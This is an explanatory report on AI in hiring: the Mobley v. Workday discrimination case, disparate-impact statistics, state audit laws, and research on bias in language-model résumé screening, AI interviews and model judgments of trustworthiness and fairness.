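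The age claims face a separate legal risk. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled that only employees, not applicants, can sue over disparate impact under the age discrimination law. The Chicago case concerned a 58-year-old lawyer who had applied for a job limited to people with no more than seven years' experience. Lin disagrees with those courts, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question early, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. If a higher court sides with Workday, the federal age claims will fail however strong the statistics are.

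On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. They argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the AI may reproduce past bias. Workday denies this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for, and that customers keep "full control and human oversight".

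Workday opposed the class action on November 10, 2026, and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject. The disputed features are Candidate Skills Match, a second matching tool called Spotlight, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. According to Workday, two different companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000.

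The configuration argument is a serious objection to a group lawsuit. If each employer's settings determine who gets a low score, one trial can't answer the question for hundreds of employers. The argument is a weaker defense to liability, because a recruiter with 500 applications may read only those marked "strong". The score then largely decides the outcome, even though a person presses the reject button.

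Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence about the feature's effect, because people joined the case after many rejections and would report mostly bad outcomes from any employer. A better test would compare older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

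### Proving disparate impact in hiring

An applicant who claims disparate impact has to identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity between groups. A race or sex case then follows the same steps as the effects test in lending, and the employer has to defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Age cases are easier to defend, because the employer only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

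A common starting point is the four-fifths test, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for race, sex and ethnic origin. The test divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If a screening tool passes 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7, so the tool fails the test.

The test doesn't account for how many people applied. Chance alone could easily produce a gap between 30% and 21% with 100 applicants in each group, but is very unlikely to do so with 1,000 in each. Rates of 30% and 27% pass the test with a ratio of 0.9, but with 10,000 applicants in each group, that gap is also very unlikely to be due to chance. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance.

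The result also depends on whose applicants the auditor counts. Here two employers use the same tool.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Ratio of Y's rate to X's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 of 200 (60%) | 336 of 800 (42%) | 0.7 |
| Bank | 80 of 800 (10%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 0.7 |
| Both together | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 1.75 |

Group Y does worse at both employers, but looks favored in the combined figures because most of its members applied to the warehouse, which accepts more people. With other numbers, the combined figures can show a disparity that no single employer has. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford University research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit of its combined results and still systematically screen people out.

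In *Mobley*, Lin has accepted that national statistics can prove the effect of a common policy even if some employers show no disparity. Those statistics would have to account for which jobs each group applied for.

### Why applicants rarely have the data

Each of these calculations requires knowing how many people in each group applied and how many were selected. A rejected applicant knows only about their own application. The employer has the other applicants' records, often on the vendor's servers, but may never have asked for anyone's age.

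Even a lawsuit may not produce the records. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she considered the tests confidential legal advice because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to advise the company. Workday can tell customers that it tests for bias without showing the results to the people suing it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's law firm recommends that other companies organize their testing this way.

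Beeler also found that Workday didn't have legal control of its customers' applicant data, although its contracts let it release the data under a court order. Some employers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She did order Workday to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools.

Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. That would miss applicants who leave the year off, which older applicants have the most reason to do. Experiments on other companies' screening models can show that bias is possible, but not that Workday's tools are biased.

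### When many employers share one system

Suppose a qualified person applies to 20 employers, and each has a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 reject the person is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. If all 20 employers use one system that makes the same error everywhere, the chance is 70%. If the employers are split evenly among four independent systems, it is 0.7^4, or about 24%.

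Whether employers use separate systems or share one, six of them on average accept such a person, and each employer makes the same number of mistakes. An audit of one employer therefore can't detect the difference. But when employers share a system, they all wrongly reject the same people, so applying to more employers doesn't help those people.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing a system can also hurt employers, even if the system is more accurate than their own judgment. In a small example, two employers each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is strong. They choose in random order, and whoever goes second picks from the two who are left. An employer's own judgment ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, and the shared system does so 60% of the time. Otherwise, the strong candidate is equally likely to come second or last. The table shows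 how often an employer hires the strong candidate.

| | Other employer uses its own judgment | Other employer uses the system |
|---|---|---|
| This employer uses its own judgment | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| This employer uses the system | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each employer does better with the system, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, each ends up with 40.0%, down from 40.6%. When they judge candidates separately, the employer that chooses second might spot a strong candidate whom the other missed, but a shared ranking gives it no new information.

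The loss is small, and it disappears if the system is accurate enough. If the system ranked the strong candidate top 90% of the time, both employers would miss that person only 5% of the time, compared with nearly 19% using their own judgment. Some applicants may also gain from a shared system. In a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, shared evaluations match more applicants with their first-choice employer, because all the employers want the same applicants.

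There is evidence that different AI systems make the same mistakes. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems that classify images, speech and text. They found that more people got wrong results from every system than would have if the systems' errors were independent. When one system improved, the improvement rarely helped the people whom all the others had failed. Those systems didn't screen job applicants, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in hiring.

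It is also unclear how closely Workday's customers resemble the 20 employers that use one system. A résumé that matches one job posting may not match another. Workday says employers customize its tools, and the more they do, the less the tools' errors should coincide. The plaintiffs need to show that some common component affects applicants across employers.

### Audits, state laws and consumer reports

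Federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact, which leaves much of its enforcement to states, cities and private lawsuits. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor calculate the software's selection ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary and tell applicants about the software. The law sets no minimum ratio, doesn't cover age or disability, and often lets employers rely on audits that pool several companies' data.

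New York City's Local Law 144 applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found only 18 published audits. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, but they deter few employers if nobody looks for violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible agency had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

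Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming an AI system, Mills reports. An applicant still has to prove the disparity.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintentionally. It also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, do more to address missing evidence. They require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, although applicants still have to obtain it. A court can also consider whether an employer tested for bias.

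Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that requires notice, explanations of unfavorable decisions, and opportunities to correct data and ask for human review. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. That day, companies covered by California's privacy rules must also start meeting similar requirements when they use technology in place of human judgment in hiring. An employer whose recruiters genuinely review the software's suggestions may fall outside California's requirements.

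A lawsuit against Eightfold, another hiring software company, does not depend on comparing groups. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued in California in January 2026. They say Eightfold gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5, which they argue is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they are right, an employer needs an applicant's permission to obtain the report and must give the applicant a copy before using it to reject them, and the applicant can dispute errors.

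Eightfold says it uses only data that applicants or its customers provide, and doesn't scrape social media. The dispute is partly about whether the company compiles reports on people, as a credit bureau does, or only supplies software that employers use to analyze their own files. A win for the plaintiffs would give applicants a chance to correct a false entry while the job was still open. Employers could still reject them by applying a poor criterion to an accurate report.

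## Experiments on machine résumé screening and interviews

Researchers can test a publicly available language model without an employer's permission, even though Workday can keep its own bias tests from the people suing it. They usually run a correspondence audit, in which they submit matched applications that differ only in a signal such as a name and compare the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In the largest such experiment, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back.

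### Audits with conflicting results

In an early audit of language models, published in 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers and can rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job description. The researchers put different names on more than 500 résumés and compared them with more than 500 job descriptions. The models significantly favored white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%.

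In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested newer models and got a different result. They copied the design of the 83,000-application experiment but replaced the employers with 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, they wrote four pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, then asked each model whether to call the applicant.

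OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference, 2.12% of all pairs, is almost the same as the gap among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names. A second set of profiles tested for differences by sex. The table gives gaps in percentage points for five of the models.

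| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favor of white names | 1.92 in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favor of Black names | 2.12 in favor of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favor of Black names | 0.18 in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and his co-authors suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave better first reversed the bias and then began to remove it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they used only one model as the "before" in their comparison. They also made every model answer in one word and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models, which an employer might leave on.

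A model's bias also depends on the task. Llama-3.1-8B was harsher on mortgage applications from minority neighborhoods, but it favored Black job applicants by 3.01 points, the largest such gap in the hiring audit.

Sex gaps can also change direction within hiring, since a model might prefer women when choosing whom to call but suggest paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to play either an ordinary or a senior recruiter and estimate a salary. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in every case.

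Those versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager" where the man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Much of the original gap came from these descriptions. The researchers gave both sexes the same descriptions in 300 of the résumés, changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male version still got a significantly higher estimate from three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four playing the senior one.

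Checking race and sex separately can also hide a bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, so an average for all Black applicants would understate the bias against Black men.

### Realistic prompts and attempted remedies

Most audits give the model little more than a résumé and a job title. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favor of Black and female applicants. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in the test without these details, but they did not remove the new gaps.

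The limit on how many applicants the model can accept may explain part of this. A slight preference has little effect when the model can accept every qualified applicant, because it rarely has to choose between two similar ones. With a strict limit, many applicants are close to the cut-off, and a slight preference can decide who is accepted.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal numbers. They found the patterns associated with race and sex and neutralized them while the model read each application. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Tripathy and Buckmann did roughly the reverse when they pushed a mortgage model toward refusing people. Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers.

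Deleting names is easier, but the models in these tests could also infer race from details such as a college affiliation. Fairness instructions have had mixed results for other traits. Keita and colleagues reported that they reduced GPT-4's bias against résumés that listed disability-related awards. A study of African American English, however, found that such measures only hid the bias on the surface.

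### A screening tool in use

Researchers rarely get data from the tools that employers buy. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) summarizes an exception, a study by Rishi Bommasani and four colleagues. They followed 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers that all used the same vendor's tool. The tool marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

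About 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied for positions where the tool failed the four-fifths test for their group. If the tool had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favored group, another 40,000 of their applications would have advanced. The disparity disappeared when the researchers pooled all the positions, which can happen when groups apply for different jobs.

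The study used real applicants rather than matched pairs, so differences in qualifications might explain some of the gaps. It is better evidence of who lost out than of whether the tool responded to signs of race.

It also provides some of the missing evidence on what happens when employers share a system. Of the people who sent four applications through the vendor, 10% received no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the data from the 83,000-application experiment, but the applicants in that experiment were fictitious and had broadly similar qualifications, so employers had less reason to agree on whom to reject. Some real applicants are unqualified for all four jobs, so part of the excess may be agreement about weak candidates, and the rest may be a shared mistake.

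### Models that prefer machine-written résumés

Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumés, and the employer may use the same model to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether using the same model as the employer gives applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common and removed the opening summary, where applicants describe their experience and goals. Several models each wrote a new summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, in random order and without the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger.

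The five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, chose their own summaries far more often than human ones. After the researchers adjusted for quality, the bias ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. This is the gap between the probability that a model picks its own summary and the probability that it picks the human one. If GPT-4o picks its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%, the gap is 82 points. With a gap of 67 points, a model picks its own summary about 83.5% of the time. Smaller models showed less bias, and one of the smallest showed none.

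Without the quality adjustment, a model might simply be choosing the better summary. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem in three ways:

- They told the models to keep their summaries within the usual length of the human ones.
- They adjusted statistically for features such as word length, tone, pronouns and similarity to the rest of the résumé.
- They paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B each tended to choose their own summary even when these readers preferred the human one.

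The statistical adjustment is the weakest of these because it can account for features such as the number of pronouns, but not for whether a summary mentions the most relevant job. The human readers could judge that, but only three of them judged each type of comparison, with 30 pairs each. The study makes it unlikely that quality explains the whole gap, but a more exact figure would require many more readers, preferably professional recruiters.

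The models were also probably not favoring their own summaries in particular. When they compared their own summaries with another model's, most of the bias disappeared. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own by 12 to 15.5 points after the statistical adjustment, but showed no significant bias when the researchers used human judgments of quality instead. Most of the large effect therefore seems to be a preference for machine-written over human-written prose. An applicant might gain nearly as much from using any good model as from using the employer's.

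To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each of 30 rounds per occupation, the model received two résumés for each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary the model had written, and chose four of the ten. The résumés with machine-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. The writing should matter less in a real applicant pool, where people differ in more than their summaries.

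The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to judge only the content and ignore whether a person or an AI system had written it. In the second, they took a majority vote among the model and two much smaller models that had little or no such bias. The table shows the remaining gap in percentage points.

| Evaluating model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
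| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Random choices would achieve much of the same reduction as the vote, which looks like the better remedy. If two coin flips replaced the small models, GPT-4o's summary would win when both coins landed in its favor, which happens 25% of the time, or when the coins disagreed and GPT-4o broke the tie in its own favor, which happens 0.5 × 91% = 45.5% of the time. It would therefore win 70.5% of the time and lose 29.5%, so the gap would fall from 82 points to 41. An employer would need to check that the small models can recognize a good candidate and aren't just adding noise.

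If every applicant had a model rewrite their résumé to game the screener, the advantage would mostly disappear, and employers would learn even less about applicants from their summaries.

### Job interviews with a voice agent

An interview can reveal things that a résumé leaves out, but it takes up a recruiter's time. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI voice agent (a language model that can hold a spoken conversation) on applicants for real jobs. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients.

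The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI system. Human recruiters reviewed every interview, along with a language and reasoning test, and decided whom to hire.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
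|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Only 15% of the company's recruiters had expected the agent to lead to more offers. The increases are too large to be due to chance. The AI group had more employees after a month because more of its applicants got offers and started work. In both groups, 82% of the people who started were still there a month later.

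The transcripts suggest that this was because the agent covered more topics, an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, who more often cut an interview short when an applicant seemed unsuitable. Recruiters may have made offers to some applicants whose interviews a human would have ended early. Recruiters also judged their own interviews in one group and recordings of the agent's interviews in the other. When the agent had conducted the interview, they relied less on the interview and more on the language test.

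Among applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI interviewer. Convenience probably mattered, because the agent could call at any time. Those who chose it scored slightly lower on the language and reasoning tests, so employers could treat the choice as information about an applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* warns that once they do, weaker candidates often end up worse off than if everyone had been assigned an interviewer at random.

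In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of the people interviewed by the agent said they had felt discriminated against because of their sex, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey. The agent had a technical failure in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue talking to a machine.

Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment. He said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice agents are probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

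### Other interview trials

Recorded interviews, in which applicants answer set questions on their own, put off more applicants than live ones do. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three kinds of technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned about 3,300 applicants to different procedures. About 85% continued when there was no interview, 68% when there was a live online interview and 40% when there was a recorded one. Recorded interviews deterred many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair and expected to face more competition.

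A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters both scored the answers of the applicants who did finish. The tool's scores were at least twice as good at predicting who would have a job a year later and how senior it would be. The tool also gave women and underrepresented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer influenced how they scored the rest.

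*Better Together* (2025) reports a similar loss of applicants. Of 4,323 people who applied for four engineering jobs, 1,108 completed an AI interview. A larger experiment in the same research had about 37,000 applicants. Adding an AI interview before human selection raised the pass rate in the final human interview by about 20 percentage points. The final interviewers didn't know which process had selected each candidate. Part of the gain may be because people who complete an extra interview probably want the job more.

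The trials all show that AI interviews can help an employer choose among the people who take them. The number of applicants the employer loses varies between trials, and seems to depend on whether the machine holds a conversation and on how many other jobs the applicants could get.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

Because of the selective labels problem, a screening model may keep giving low scores to people from backgrounds that the employer has rarely interviewed.

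Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed a screener that values what an interview would teach the employer. It scores each applicant like this:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty term is larger for applicants who differ from the people in the training data, especially in ways that rarely varied among them. Statisticians use 1.96 to calculate a 95% confidence interval, so the score is an optimistic estimate of how good the applicant might be. Here is an invented example with two applicants and one interview slot.

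| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Similar people interviewed before | Many | Few |
| Predicted chance of being hired | 30% | 25% |
| Uncertainty | 2 points | 10 points |
| Score | 30 + 1.96 × 2 = 33.9 | 25 + 1.96 × 10 = 44.6 |

An ordinary model would select A for an interview, but this one selects B. Suppose the employer then interviews enough people like B to reduce the uncertainty to 2 points. The next such applicant would score 23.9 and rank below A if the model now predicts a 20% chance, or score 38.9 and rank above A if it predicts 35%. The bonus gives unfamiliar applicants a chance to prove themselves, but it shrinks as the employer gathers evidence about people like them.

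The researchers tested this on 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone and hired about 10% of those it interviewed. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The table compares the company's recruiters with an ordinary model and the exploring model when each chooses the same number of people to interview.

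| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models chose people whom the company was far more likely to hire, but the ordinary model cut the Black and Hispanic share of those selected by more than half. The exploring model's hiring success rate was about five percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, but the evidence it gathered should improve future choices, which could make up for the loss.

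Many of the people the two models chose never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated the models' hiring rates from the results of similar applicants who did. These estimates would be too high if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't record. Because the company assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random, the researchers could check for this by comparing strict screeners with lenient ones. If screeners could spot such weaknesses, the strictest ones should have picked better candidates, but they didn't. That is reassuring, but the company never used either model to choose whom to interview.

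The main version of the exploring model used race, ethnicity and sex as inputs. An American employer that gave an applicant a bonus partly for being Black would risk a claim of disparate treatment. A version without those inputs still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did, because the bonus also rewards an unusual education or work history.

### What counts as a good hire

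A correspondence audit doesn't measure whether anyone would be good at the job. A model that picked applicants at random would pass a large audit of names but be useless to an employer. The self-preference study does measure quality, but only how well a paragraph is written. Its résumés included those of salespeople and chefs, and while good writing may be part of a sales job, it is weak evidence that someone is a good chef.

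Jabarian and Henkel used the company's own standard of whether new employees start work and stay for a month. Staying matters in call centers, where many people leave within a year. But someone may stay because they have no better offer, and a month is too short to show whether they become good at the work. In the abstract of the study's 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

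*A Brave New World of Hiring* measures employment a year later, which covers a longer period and doesn't depend on one company's opinion. The data come from LinkedIn profiles, which not everyone has or keeps up to date. Employment also reflects other employers' preferences, so a tool could predict it well by recognizing the people employers tend to favor, whether or not they do better work. However, that wouldn't easily explain why this tool gave women and minorities higher scores than recruiters did.

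*Hiring as Exploration* defines a good candidate as someone the company would hire after an interview and who would accept the offer. If the company's interviewers like people who share their hobbies, a model can improve its hiring rate by selecting more such people for interviews. Exploration can't correct this, because it changes only who gets an interview. For the few employees with performance ratings and promotion records, the models' scores seemed to predict success on the job better than the recruiters' preferences did, but the evidence is limited.

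## How language models judge trustworthiness, and an agent that hired shop staff

Researchers have tested what language models count in someone's favor when the models lend money or divide up something scarce. Unlike résumé audits, which vary details that should make no difference, these experiments vary things that should matter, such as a person's honesty. Most of them use imaginary people, but an AI agent in San Francisco has hired real shop staff and decided to dismiss one of them. An AI agent is a language model given tools, a budget or accounts that let it act as well as advise.

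### Competence, integrity and benevolence

Researchers who study trust between people often divide trustworthiness into competence (being able to do what you promise), integrity (keeping to honest principles) and benevolence (wishing the other person well). In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) tested whether language models respond to the same qualities.

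The study described people who differed in these qualities and in age, religion and gender. In five scenarios, models made decisions such as how much to lend a small-business owner, how much to donate to a nonprofit's founder, how to rate a boss, and whether to trust a babysitter. The study was published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2026 and compared about 43,000 simulated decisions with the answers of about 1,000 people.

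Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) found that models and people both favored those who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning. But people tended to form a single overall impression, while the models scored each quality almost separately. Suppose a borrower deserves 9 points out of 10 for competence, 9 for benevolence and 2 for integrity. Adding the scores gives 20, the same total as for a borrower with 7, 7 and 6. A person who learns that the first borrower lies may also start to doubt the borrower's competence and kindness. A lender has good reason not to let skill make up for dishonesty. But an overall impression can also mislead, for example when a borrower's charm hides a hopeless business plan.

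The models' answers were also more consistent than people's. This is partly expected, because running one model repeatedly is more like asking the same person again than asking many people with different histories.

The models also favored some people for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness. When every other detail was identical, older people often got better decisions, though sometimes younger people did. Religion also affected decisions, especially when money was involved, as did gender in certain models and scenarios. Some of the differences were sizable, and Dover said they could be more systematic than human biases and sometimes stronger. One model might also reward a trait that another penalized.

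The prompt described how competent, honest and kind each person was, but a real loan application doesn't contain that information. The experiment therefore shows how trustworthiness affects models' decisions when the prompt describes it, not whether models can detect it. Asking applicants to describe their own characters wouldn't help, because liars would call themselves honest too.

When a model has little information about someone, it has to rely on what it expects of strangers. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures this expectation with the Trust Game. One player gives money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. GPT-4.1's expectations of other players closely matched people's. Those expectations may be a sensible starting point for a lender, but knowing what to expect of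 the average stranger doesn't help the lender choose between two applicants it knows little about.

### Giving out work

A loan officer can judge each borrower separately, but an allocator with a fixed supply has to compare people. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) put 20 models in charge of distributing tasks among 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks were mathematics problems and questions that required several facts. Each task counted as a benefit to its recipient, as a job might for a person. After every round, the allocator learned whether the recipient had succeeded and how equal and efficient its own allocations had been so far.

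Efficiency was the number of successes divided by their cost, which rose with the length of the recipients' answers. Inequality was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and close to 1 when one recipient gets them all. The overall score rewards allocators that do reasonably well on both:

score = (1 − Gini) × (successes ÷ cost)

The table compares three of the models with some simple rules. The columns don't multiply exactly, probably because the figures are averages over 63 sets of tasks.

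| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose from the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

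Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference, meaning that they favor total output even when the result is severe inequality. Of the four families of criteria, these models would be using expected result.

The models distributed tasks less equally than a random draw would, but if they were aiming for high output, they did poorly. The efficiency rule reached 122, while the most efficient model reached only 69. Grok 4's distribution was less equal than a random draw's and barely more efficient. The models could see only the three most recent rounds, which may have made it hard to work out who was good at the tasks. Some of the inequality may therefore come from poor judgment rather than a preference for efficiency.

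The models' priorities also changed easily. Limiting the length of their answers made them favor output even more, and threats or temptations in the prompt made their allocations more equal and less efficient. A public agency that used such a model could change who benefits by editing a few sentences of the model's instructions, without announcing a new policy.

### Judging one's own share

Models seem more concerned with equality when they receive a share themselves. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure, and asked whether its share was acceptable or it wanted to swap. An earlier study had asked 150 people the same questions.

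The researchers compared several mathematical definitions of fairness. A division is proportional if each of the four pirates gets at least a quarter of the treasure's total value, as that pirate values it. It is envy-free if no pirate would prefer another's share. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the model, which gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73. This share meets the proportional standard because it exceeds $59, a quarter of the total. But if another pirate gets the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which are worth $101 to the model, the division is not envy-free.

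One of the weaker standards allows envy if removing a single item from the other pirate's share would eliminate it. People did not distinguish sharply between some of these weaker standards. The models were much more likely to call a division fair if it was envy-free, and their approval dropped sharply as the standard weakened.

The models were also more self-interested than people. They readily accepted swaps that benefited one pirate without hurting another, but almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else and left them worse off, which people sometimes did. On individual questions, the models agreed with the matching person only 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, agreed 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4-14B.

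The criterion here is an equal share, judged from the recipient's point of view. The experiment didn't test need or merit, because no pirate in the questions had a greater need or had done more to find the treasure. It is also unclear how well the results apply to a model that allocates to others. Self-interest might help an agent bargain for a client, but a model choosing between loan applicants has no share of its own.

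Han and colleagues trained two models on people's answers. The models mostly learned to give the most common answer instead of reproducing the range of human opinion. An allocator trained this way could often match the majority's view while ignoring everyone who sees fairness differently.

### Responsibility without consequences

People often think that someone who caused their own problem has a weaker claim to help. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tests whether language models make the same judgment. In its scenario, two patients need the same kidney. One has no history of unhealthy behavior, and the other used to drink heavily, smoke or use drugs but has stopped. The study ran 12 models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared the results with earlier studies of people.

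The models held patients responsible for their unhealthy behavior about as much as people did. In a related set of scenarios, the average rating was 4.43 out of 5 among models and 4.42 among people. But the models were much less willing to say that a patient was at fault for not getting the kidney, and they disagreed with people about who should get it. The table shows how often each group gave the kidney to Patient A.

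| Who decided | Chose Patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without step-by-step reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with step-by-step reasoning | 9.4% |

Most models chose to decide at random. They also rated it more unfair than people did to decide based on Patient B's behavior, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that models which rated the patient highly responsible but chose a random draw usually acknowledged that responsibility, then set it aside, citing equal treatment.

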